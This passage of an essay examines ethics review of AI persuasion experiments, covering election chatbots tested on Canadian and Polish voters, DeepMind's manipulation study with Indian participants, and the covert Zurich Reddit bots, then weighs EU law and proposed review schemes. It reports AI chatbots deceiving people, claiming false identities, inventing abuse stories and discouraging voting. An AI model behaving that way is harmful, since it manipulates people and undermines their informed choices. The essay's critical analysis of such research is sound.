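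The team did have local knowledge. When a referee asked why it had chosen these elections, it replied that they were important and coming up soon, and that its members had expertise in both countries. Gabriela Czarnek, a Polish psychologist, covered Poland, and Gordon Pennycook and Hause Lin covered Canada. A local colleague can spot problems that a committee in Massachusetts would miss. For instance, Polish law bans campaigning from the day before a vote until the polls close, and a chatbot that praised a candidate during those hours might have broken it. But a colleague is not an independent reviewer if they want the experiment to succeed.

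In their published comments, no referee asked about ethics review, consent or whether it was wise to persuade voters during a campaign. Two referees, Vargiu and Nai, asked the team to explain the instruction on turnout more clearly, but they raised it as a question about the design.

### What consent leaves open

Even if every Canadian and Polish participant had agreed to talk to a partisan chatbot, their fellow citizens would still have an interest in the research, because they have to live with the election results.

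This concern looks remote, given that Nawrocki won the Polish runoff by about 370,000 votes. If one in ten of the 2,118 participants had switched, all in the same direction, about 210 votes would have moved. But 1,046 participants talked to a chatbot that supported Nawrocki and 1,072 to one that supported Trzaskowski, so most of the changes would have cancelled out.

However, national totals can hide close local races. Canadians elect their members of parliament in 343 districts. In 2025, the Liberals won one of them, Terrebonne in Quebec, by a single vote after a recount. The experiment had four or five participants per district on average, and random assignment does not guarantee balance among so few people. There is no evidence that the experiment affected Terrebonne or any other seat, but the team could have reduced the risk by leaving out close districts, as OpenAI left out states with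 close Senate races when it tested GPT-4o.

The same objection applies to Americans who experiment on American voters, but one difference is that researchers are harder to hold accountable when participants live abroad. A voter in Kraków who thinks MIT made a mistake has less influence over the university than a voter in Ohio, who can complain to a regulator or a member of Congress. Polish authorities may never learn that the study took place.

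Lawmakers also treat foreign persuasion as a separate problem. The Canada Elections Act prohibits foreigners from unduly influencing voters during a campaign, including by knowingly spending money to directly promote or oppose a candidate. Since October 2025, EU rules have barred companies from selling political advertising services to sponsors outside the Union in the three months before a vote. These laws target campaigns, and nobody appears to have suggested that the experiments broke any election law. But the laws protect the electorate as a whole, and an individual voter cannot waive that protection by signing a consent form.

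A committee in the voters' own country could weigh this interest, if its rules allowed it to consider people outside the study. It would also need to know what the chatbots told people. Like the AI Security Institute, the team withholds the conversations to prevent misuse, but it considers requests for access case by case.

### DeepMind's participants in India

Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation experiments with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They had good reason to include India, because most earlier studies of AI persuasion used British and American participants, and companies that test their models only on Westerners can't know how well their safeguards protect everyone else.

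The results support that reasoning. The researchers compared India with Britain and the United States on four outcomes in each of three subjects, and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. British and American participants usually resembled each other. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to give up money and to agree to an action such as signing a petition. But the conversation or cards were less likely to strengthen their existing opinions.

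These results don't show that Indians are easier to manipulate. The researchers compared countries using all participants, including those who only read the cards and never talked to an AI. Indians may have been more willing to sign petitions and give money, whatever they read. The policies also differed between countries.

The stakes also differed between countries. In the policy study, people could give away a bonus of $3 in the US and ₹180, or about $2, in India. In the finance study, Americans could stake $1 and Indians ₹180. India's advisory national minimum wage was ₹178 a day for years, so the researchers were asking some people to part with roughly a day's pay at that rate. Crowd workers with a computer probably earn more, and DeepMind presumably paid everyone in full. Still, an Indian reviewer might have asked whether participants felt free to refuse a request that seemed to come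 from a local charity.

Akbulut and colleagues thank fifteen people for help with collecting data in India. The only ethics committee they name is HuBREC, DeepMind's own.

### What Indian guidelines require

India's main guidelines come from the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a government body that issued the current version in 2017. They cover biomedical research conducted in India, as well as social and behavioural research "for health". An Indian ethics committee must review such work. A study that deceives participants goes to the full committee even if the risk is low, whereas American researchers can sometimes get an exemption for such studies. The guidelines also require research with foreign funding or partners to get approval from the Health Ministry's Screening Committee.

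The guidelines would probably cover only one of DeepMind's three topics. The health study, which used invented supplements for sleep, digestion and inflammation, looks like behavioural research for health, although DeepMind could reply that it was studying the AI and used the supplements only as test material. The experiments on farm subsidies and investment funds seem to fall outside the guidelines, even though they used the same manipulative tactics.

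Swiss law also separates health research from other research, so the Zurich team did not need its committee's permission. In both countries, a study that tries to change people's political views can require less outside review than one that tries to change their views about health.

Indian social scientists drew up ethical guidelines in 2000, but these are voluntary and concern health research. Outside health, a foreign company that recruits Indians online seems to be under no general duty to have an Indian ethics committee review its study. Data protection law does not make up for this, because India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act exempts much research from its duties if researchers meet certain standards and do not use the data to make decisions about individuals. Under rules issued in November 2025, most of those duties start only after eighteen months.

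### How online panels bypass local review

Twenty years ago, a foreign researcher who wanted to study Indian villagers usually needed a visa, interviewers, somewhere to work and a local university, which would often have insisted on its own ethics review. An online panel makes all of this unnecessary. The researcher selects "India", writes a questionnaire and pays by card.

The panel company can enforce minimum pay, handle complaints and let members decline studies that involve deception, as Prolific does. But it earns money from researchers and doesn't normally judge whether the knowledge gained is worth the risk to participants, so it does not replace the missing ethics committee.

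Many ethics rules are also written for research that happens at a site. Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement, which universities must follow to receive federal research money, requires a Canadian researcher working abroad to get approval both at home and from the review body at the research site, "if any". When participants answer from their own phones, there may be no site and so no second reviewer. The policy also doesn't cover an American team that recruits Canadians online without involving a Canadian institution.

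The participants' location may not even be known. The Zurich team's bots replied to Reddit users who could have been in any country.

| | Rules that follow the researcher | Rules that follow the participant | Rules that follow the funder | Rules that follow the platform or AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | University policy | Some state laws, such as California's ban on deceptive bots that hide what they are to sway votes or sales | The Common Rule, for federally funded research at home or abroad | Federal law against deceptive business practices |
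| United Kingdom | University policy | Data protection law; separate review for research on health-service patients | The research councils' ethics requirements | The Online Safety Act, which does not require ethics review of experiments |
| Canada | The Tri-Council Policy Statement, through the university | Privacy law; limits on foreign influence in elections | The Tri-Council Policy Statement, as a condition of federal research money | Privacy law for companies |
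| India | Institutional policy | ICMR guidelines, for health research conducted in India; data protection law | Government screening of foreign-supported health research | Information technology rules for online services |
| European Union | National law and university policy | The General Data Protection Regulation | Ethics review for EU-funded projects | The AI Act; the Digital Services Act |

Ethics review depends mostly on where the researchers work and who funds them. The laws that apply because of where participants live mainly protect their data or their elections, and don't require anyone to weigh a study's risks against its value. India's health guidelines are the main exception in the table.

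The EU's data protection law can apply to researchers outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it. It could have applied to the Polish experiment, in which the team recorded participants' political opinions and passed them to AI models. Lawyers might disagree about whether a single conversation counts as monitoring. If only the panel company could identify participants, it would also be arguable whether the team held personal data.

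The Common Rule leaves foreign laws in force where they give participants more protection, and OHRP gives American committees a compilation of research standards from more than a hundred countries. But a reviewer has to think to check it, and many probably don't for a twenty-minute online survey.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI systems and their uses. It can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use the system or its output.

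Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

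The Polish experiment took place after the ban began, but probably didn't come close to breaking it. The chatbots mostly offered facts and arguments, and it would be strange to call a changed vote significant harm when each candidate had millions of willing supporters. The assurance of neutrality was deceptive, but deception alone doesn't violate the ban.

Two exemptions would probably have covered the experiment anyway. The act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing on a system before it goes on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, developers may experiment with techniques that the act would ban in a consumer product. So DeepMind could probably have run its manipulation study in France or Germany, subject to data protection law and any national rules on research.

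The exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in "real-world conditions", outside a laboratory or simulation. The act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems this way, and its list of high-risk systems includes AI intended to influence how people vote. A company that wanted to test a chatbot designed to do this on voters would have to submit a testing plan to a national authority and register the test, which could normally last no more than six months.

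The company would also need informed consent. Before the test, it must tell participants the test's nature, aims and duration, that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask for the system's decisions or recommendations to be reversed or disregarded. It must date and document the consent and give each person a copy. Private companies have no equivalent of the American waiver for research that would be impracticable if consent were required. A covert test of an election chatbot on European voters would therefore be very hard to run lawfully under these rules.

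The regime concerns companies checking a product against the act's requirements, so a university studying persuasion for its own sake would normally rely on the research exemption. A chatbot that promotes a food supplement, or argues about cash payments when no vote is near, is not on the high-risk list merely because it is persuasive. The act doesn't create ethics committees, but it leaves in place any ethics review that national or EU law already requires.

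The EU AI Act's articles on real-world testing and consent began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with most of the act. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply the same day, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for systems such as election chatbots. As of December 2026, companies therefore have rules for testing these chatbots but do not yet have to meet the standards that the tests are meant to check.

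### Ethics dumping

The European Commission began using the term "ethics dumping" in 2013 to describe researchers using practices abroad, in countries with weaker oversight, that would be unacceptable at home. Some researchers do this on purpose, and others because they don't know or don't ask about local standards. The best-known cases are medical. In American-funded trials of cervical-cancer screening in India, researchers left more than 100,000 women in comparison groups unscreened, although screening was already known to save lives.

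The main code against the practice is the TRUST Code, which an EU-funded project published in 2018. Researchers who follow it should seek approval from a committee in the host country wherever one exists, even if they already have approval at home. They should also involve local people in planning the study, and should not normally do research in a poorer country that would be prohibited in a richer one. The European Commission applies the code to the projects it funds. The code does not bind DeepMind's privately funded research, and it was written for poorer settings, so it is less useful to Canadians and Poles.

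*Nature*, which published the election experiments, adopted guidance in 2022 based on the code. The guidance encourages, but does not require, authors who work across borders to state whether a local ethics committee approved the study and, if not, to explain why.

The fear that political persuaders will practise on poorer countries has a precedent. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, describes how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. According to the paper, the firm chose those countries partly for their weak data protection laws. This was campaign work, however, so no ethics committee would have reviewed it in any country. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, and Akbulut and colleagues thank Isaac, among others, for reviewing the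 manipulation study.

No published AI persuasion study has been shown to have moved abroad to escape ethics review, and in the two main cases here, the evidence suggests that this was not the reason. MIT had already exempted the American election experiment, including the instruction to discourage voting, so the team had little to gain by going abroad, and it used a milder design there. DeepMind used the same manipulative tactics on British and American participants as on Indian ones. None of its participants were in the EU, but nothing suggests that it was avoiding the AI Act, which would probably have exempted the study.

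Careless ethics dumping is harder to rule out. If no Indian committee reviewed the supplement experiment, DeepMind may have unintentionally skipped a step that Indian guidelines require. Published studies are also unlikely to reveal deliberate ethics dumping, because a company that tested a persuasive chatbot abroad to avoid scrutiny would have no duty to publish the results and little reason to.

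## Proposals for a specialised review

No university or government appears to have set up an ethics committee specifically for AI persuasion experiments. The closest proposal is from Sen and colleagues, who suggest that existing committees create a specialised process for "social challenge studies", meaning research that deliberately exposes people or communities to a risk, such as deception or loss of privacy, to learn from it. Their examples include bots on social media and surveys about conspiracy theories, so most experiments in which an AI misleads people would qualify. Others have proposed adding a panel that considers harm to society, consulting the people affected, or relying on journals, funders and platforms to enforce standards.

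### Rules from trials that infect volunteers

Sen and colleagues adapt rules from medicine to social research. The rules govern studies in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, often to test a vaccine. In these studies the doctors create the danger themselves, and the rules for limiting it are unusually explicit. An ethics committee would apply the adapted rules before a social study starts and keep checking while it runs.

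| Standard | In an infection trial | In a social challenge study |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of alternatives | Show that no other method can answer the question | Show that no alternative gives knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism, and document why |
| Lowest effective dose | Use the smallest dose of the pathogen that works | Limit how often, how long and how intensely people meet the harmful content |
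| Third-party risk | Isolate infectious volunteers | Contain the exposure where possible and debrief bystanders |
| Monitoring | Watch volunteers closely and have treatment ready | Check for harm during the study and follow people up afterwards |
| Right to withdraw | Let volunteers leave at any time without penalty | Do the same, or justify why people can't leave and debrief them at the end |

Considering the dose participants receive can reduce harm without spoiling a study. Sen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Clifford and Sullivan followed people who had answered 18 survey questions about conspiracy theories. Just answering the questions raised conspiracy beliefs by about 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey asked people to choose between the conspiracy theory and another explanation, instead of asking them to agree or disagree.

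Researchers who hide a study from the people in it would have to justify the deception to an oversight board, show that no less harmful design would work, keep the exposure small, prepare a debriefing and be open about their methods afterwards. If they can't get consent from individuals, they should get approval from the community, for example from a forum's moderators or the platform. The Common Rule does not require community approval.

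The framework would help a committee that doesn't know what to ask about a chatbot. It would do less for a committee like Zurich's, which gave sensible advice but couldn't enforce it, because Sen and colleagues propose no new powers. They present their standards as the start of a discussion, and no committee seems to have tried them yet. Their list of the US conditions for waiving consent is also out of date and omits the condition on identifiable information, which matters if a bot profiles people.

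### A covert forum experiment, standard by standard

Suppose a team wants to know whether AI-written comments change more minds than human ones on a debating forum where nobody suspects a bot. As in the Zurich experiment, the team plans to disguise its accounts, guess members' personal details and let the bot invent a life story.

The standard of scientific rationale requires a design that can answer the research question. Reviewers should insist on a fair comparison, in which the team randomly assigns each post a reply from either the AI or a recruited human writer. A team that can't arrange this has little justification for deceiving people, because the study is unlikely to answer its question.

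The team would pass the test of alternatives too easily. It could use archived posts, or recruit members who agree to meet disguised bots at some point, but neither is as realistic as an experiment on people who suspect nothing. Sen and colleagues include realism among the things an alternative must match, so researchers planning almost any covert study could claim that no alternative is adequate. Reviewers would do better to ask which of the team's questions really need unsuspecting people. The team can use volunteers to test whether guessed profiles make arguments more persuasive. It has a better case for secrecy if it wants to know how much suspicion protects people.

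The dose depends on the comments' content as well as their number. Jaidka and Ahmed counted 1,532 comments, with a median length of 226 words, on 1,515 threads in the archive of the Zurich bots' posts. Nearly every thread therefore got a single comment, but the comments included invented stories of abuse, which raised the dose. To lower it, the team should drop the invented life stories first, then the profiles.

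The team should also post no more comments than it needs. If the AI persuaded 17% of posters and human writers persuaded 3%, as in the Zurich results, the team would need about 70 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI doubled the human rate to 6%, the team would need about 750 in each group. It can't know in advance which is closer to the truth, but it could start with a small sample and continue only if the result is unclear, using a stricter statistical test because it would be analysing the data more than once. The Zurich team posted 1,783 comments, although it was also comparing three kinds of bot, which requires more comments.

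The research team can't screen anonymous forum members the way doctors screen volunteers for illness. Sen and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out what a "healthy" participant would be online. The team could avoid threads about abuse, suicide or disability, which would protect some vulnerable people but miss those discussing other topics.

An experiment on a public forum cannot isolate bystanders, since anyone can read the thread. The researchers could ask the moderators for a separate area where members know that some commenters may be bots. Otherwise, they could add a notice to every bot comment when the experiment ends, so that later readers know a bot wrote it.

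Monitoring requires rules for when to stop the experiment and someone outside the team to read the comments as they are posted. The team might pause if a bot claims a personal history or if a community member confides something distressing to it. Straub and Burton (2025), in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, recommend setting such rules in advance. They cite an experiment in which researchers publicly corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The corrections led those users to share more low-quality and toxic content.

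The right to withdraw is the hardest standard to meet, because people can't leave a study they don't know about. Sen and colleagues would accept a good justification, a debriefing and a chance for participants to withdraw their data. The team could offer more by announcing that researchers may test disguised bots on the forum in the next six months and letting members opt out. Members would be a little warier, but they wouldn't know which comments to distrust.

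A plan that meets the standards would be much smaller. It might consist of a few hundred comments, without invented personal histories or profiles, on a forum that has agreed to host them. Most of the standards would only shrink the experiment, and the need for community approval is the only one that would clearly have stopped the Zurich team.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to consider the long-range risks to society that the Common Rule excludes from ethics committees' reviews. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure and its first year.

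Researchers applying for certain Stanford grants must include a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about them. The funder first chooses the projects it wants to support. At least two professors from different fields then read each statement and can ask the researchers for changes. The funder releases the money only after the process is complete, but it keeps the final decision. According to the Stanford Ethics and Society Review website, the exchange takes one to two weeks.

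In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the small-grant winners, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The survey is the best evidence that any of these schemes changes research, but it isn't strong. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 projects replied, they were judging the review's effect on their own work, and some had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of the review.

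One team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present, which is a real change to the product. Another team, developing sensors to detect stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in its papers, which does little to stop an employer from misusing the sensors.

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, told the US National Science Foundation that the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Reviewers raised deliberate misuse as a concern in 61% of the institute's projects. Persuasion studies would often raise the same concern, because instructions that make a chatbot more persuasive work equally well for a propagandist.

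The scheme's website also mentions research that might affect an election's result. A panel of this kind could have asked the researchers who tested chatbots on American, Canadian and Polish voters to leave out close districts, or not to discourage anyone from voting. But the scheme leaves harm to participants to the ordinary committee. It also covers only projects that need one of its grants, and a team can run a chatbot experiment quite cheaply without one. If researchers change their design after they get the money, as the Zurich team changed its design after review, the panel may not find out until it gets their annual report.

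Outside advice can also work without a formal panel. *Ethical Considerations for Web based Censorship Measurement* (Narayanan and Zevenbergen, 2015) discusses Encore, a tool that detected internet censorship by making website visitors' browsers request pages that might be blocked. Zevenbergen and an Oxford colleague raised ethical concerns with Encore's developers, who then changed the design significantly. Zevenbergen co-wrote this account of his own influence, but it shows that two well-informed people can sometimes prompt changes that a committee didn't.

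### Asking the people affected

Stanford's reviewers are professors, but Straub and Burton would also involve the people being studied. Randomly chosen social media users would be paid to sit on citizen juries that discuss proposed studies. Advisory boards would represent particular communities, and small groups could try out an intervention and say whether it felt intrusive. The results would go to the ethics committee, which would still make the decision. Researchers could choose whether to use this consultation, so it would mostly attract teams that already care what users think.

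Even so, it would give committees some evidence of what users will tolerate. For *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit. Nearly 40% cared most about transparency, more than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research. Many were also troubled by researchers deploying bots.

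Researchers can consult a forum's members without revealing the experiment. A reader commenting on a Retraction Watch story borrowed an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argues that people can approve a type of secret, such as war plans, without hearing each one. Researchers could ask members whether they would ever accept deceptive posts for research. The reader suspected that most would say no. If so, researchers should find that out before the experiment.

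Moderators sometimes agree to live experiments. In 2016, J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of Reddit's science forum to test the effect of displaying the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Newcomers became more likely to follow the rules, and more of them joined in. The experiment observed people behaving normally, and nobody had to pretend to be someone else.

### Guidelines and reporting

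Researchers already have plenty of guidelines. The Menlo Report of 2012 adapted the Belmont principles to computer research, and the Association of Internet Researchers published the third version of its guidelines in 2020. After the Reddit experiment, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research issued a statement, recorded in the AI Incident Database as *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). The statement lists the Association's guidelines and other resources, including one Reddit forum's policy for researchers, and invites ethics committees to contact the Coalition's members for help.

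Guidelines don't help committees that haven't heard of them, and Straub and colleagues think many haven't. Shilton (2021), in *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research*, suggests that committees learn from the norms experienced internet researchers agree on, but warns that agreement among researchers doesn't make a practice right.

Reporting standards are meant to make researchers explain what they did. McKee found that only 17.5% of the AI conference papers that collected data from people reported obtaining consent. The NeurIPS conference now has a checklist that covers whether a paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained ethical approval. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of AI advice, includes a good example of this reporting. The team names the university department whose committee approved the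 work, explains that the committee doesn't issue reference numbers, and gives the raters' pay.

A checklist like this comes too late to protect anyone in the study, though researchers who expect to fill it in may plan more carefully. It also wouldn't show if a team had ignored advice that came with its approval. Readers of persuasion studies also need to know the chatbot's instructions, what participants learned and when, how many left before the debriefing, and what the committee asked the team to change.

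### Who can enforce a standard

| Who | When they can act | What they can refuse | Whom they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Usually after the experiment | Publication | Companies and others who don't need to publish |
| Funders | Before the experiment | Money | Teams with their own funds |
| Platforms | During the experiment, if they detect it | Accounts and data | Their own staff |

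Conferences sometimes reject studies on ethical grounds. The Internet Measurement Conference rejected a study of web censorship for this reason, and the researchers then sought advice from colleagues. SIGCHI, the main association for research on how people use computers, has had a research ethics committee since 2016 (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, *The Ethics of Consent*, 2025). Bernstein and colleagues object that conferences act only after the researchers have made all their decisions. Journals could partly solve this with registered reports, in which reviewers approve a study's plan before the researchers collect any data.

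Funders act early enough, but they have to ask specifically about harm to society and what researchers will do about it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that many funders ask applicants how their work will benefit society, which gives them little reason to mention harm. When one funder did ask about risks, most applicants wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Stanford's reviewers had a similar problem at first, because researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The reviewers now require researchers to explain what they will do about the risk.

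Communities and platforms can impose the quickest penalties. When the maintainers of the Linux kernel discovered that University of Minnesota researchers had been sending them flawed code, they banned the whole university from contributing, including people who had done nothing wrong. The researchers withdrew their paper from the conference that had accepted it.

Platforms are also poor judges of research about themselves. The Coalition warns that companies use ethics scandals as an excuse to keep independent researchers out, while they continue to experiment on their own users. Studies run with a platform's help can have problems too. Straub and Burton describe a prominent study of Facebook's algorithm that the company helped run. The published article didn't disclose that Facebook had made 63 changes to the algorithm during the experiment. The Coalition prefers laws that require transparency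 about experiments on the public, and cites a Minnesota law on social media manipulation as a model.

### Testing persuasion without unsuspecting people

Before the Zurich experiment became public, OpenAI had tested its models on ChangeMyView's posts without posting anything there. It collected posts and the replies people had written, had its models reply to the same posts, and asked human raters how persuasive each reply was. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o and its o1 models, all released in 2024, scored in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning that a reply from one of these models had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply.

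A company can repeat this test whenever it builds a new model. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, for example, reports persuasion tests with human raters on a nearly finished version of that model. But raters judge how persuasive an argument seems, not whether it changes their own minds. Their ratings also can't show how people react to a commenter they trust, or whether a change of opinion lasts. A random forum reply is a weak baseline. The people who wrote the posts never agreed to this use of their writing, although it intrudes on them much less than a disguised bot does.

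The forum's archive also records which replies won deltas. *Change My View?* (2026) studies these deltas in 3,051 posts with about 293,000 comments. A delta can mean that someone abandoned their opinion, adjusted it or merely conceded a good point, and the paper distinguishes between these. However, the archive can't show whether a new AI-written reply would have won a delta.

Researchers have tried to fill that gap by using models as judges. In *SAD* (2026), the best judge's scores correlated at 0.71 with the votes that real arguments received, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Votes also measure popularity more than persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asks models to predict whether a reply changed the original poster's view, and examines how their judgements differ from people's.

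Simulated users can go further because they can hold a whole conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) presents one alongside an experiment on real people, which an ethics committee had approved. Researchers need such experiments to check that a simulation behaves like a person, so simulations can reduce the number of human studies but not replace them. Simulations are also unlikely to reveal harms that nobody thought to build in, such as a survivor's distress at learning that another survivor was a bot.

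Simulations are much better at showing what the chatbot will say. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the Zurich bots claimed an identity in 42.9% of their comments. If comments generated in a trial without human participants had contained invented identities at the same rate, a reviewer who read ten of them would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one.

Studies with consenting volunteers are the closest substitute for covert exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't pass off AI text as their own. Velez and colleagues hid persuasion inside an assistant that volunteers used for eight weeks. Such studies can measure changes of opinion, follow up with participants and debrief them, none of which is easy on an anonymous forum.

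Experiments on volunteers can't show how people who would never join a study react, or how disguised bots affect trust within a community. Volunteers may also be on their guard. Researchers could measure this by randomly varying how explicit a warning volunteers receive and comparing the results. If the warnings make little difference, the scientific case for covert experiments becomes much weaker.

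### Objections to more review

More review takes time, and a study of an AI model can be out of date within months. Bernstein expected researchers to complain about red tape, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, but everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the process again, though they had all won a grant and so had reason to be content. Citizen juries would probably take longer than Stanford's two weeks. A study in which people spend fifteen minutes talking to a chatbot that openly argues for a road charge doesn't need a jury. Review boards should reserve the heavier procedures for studies that are covert, plant false beliefs or involve vulnerable people.

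One objection to the medical comparison is that doctors can measure a dose of a virus and isolate a patient, while nobody knows how much misinformation is safe. Sen and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers will have to keep revising their estimates of risk during a study. A more important objection is that people in a free society constantly try to change one another's minds without permission, so a committee that treated persuasion itself as an infection could end up restricting honest political debate. The framework makes more sense if committees apply it to deception, invented identities and the use of private information, but not to open argument.

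Researchers would also lose some realism, which is a drawback, but they often assume the loss is large without measuring it. In the experiment with sponsored books, a chatbot that openly promoted certain titles was nearly as effective as one that hid its purpose.

The most serious objection to strict review is that it restrains only the people who would publish what they learn, since propagandists and fraudsters don't submit their plans to anyone. The public needs to know what covert bots can do. This is a good reason to approve well-designed studies quickly and to count useful knowledge heavily in their favour, but it doesn't justify letting researchers do whatever a fraudster would do. Researchers, unlike fraudsters, depend on the goodwill of volunteers, moderators and platforms, and each scandal makes that goodwill harder to get.

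Companies can also change what millions of people see without asking anyone, as long as they don't call it research. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015), Michelle Meyer, who defended Facebook's study, uses the term "A/B illusion" for seeing a risk in a company's experiment but not in an untested change imposed on everybody. Her argument works well for a company that is going to give its users a persuasive chatbot anyway, since an experiment might reveal that the chatbot is harmful, but not for a covert forum experiment, because the researchers' bots would not have been there without it.
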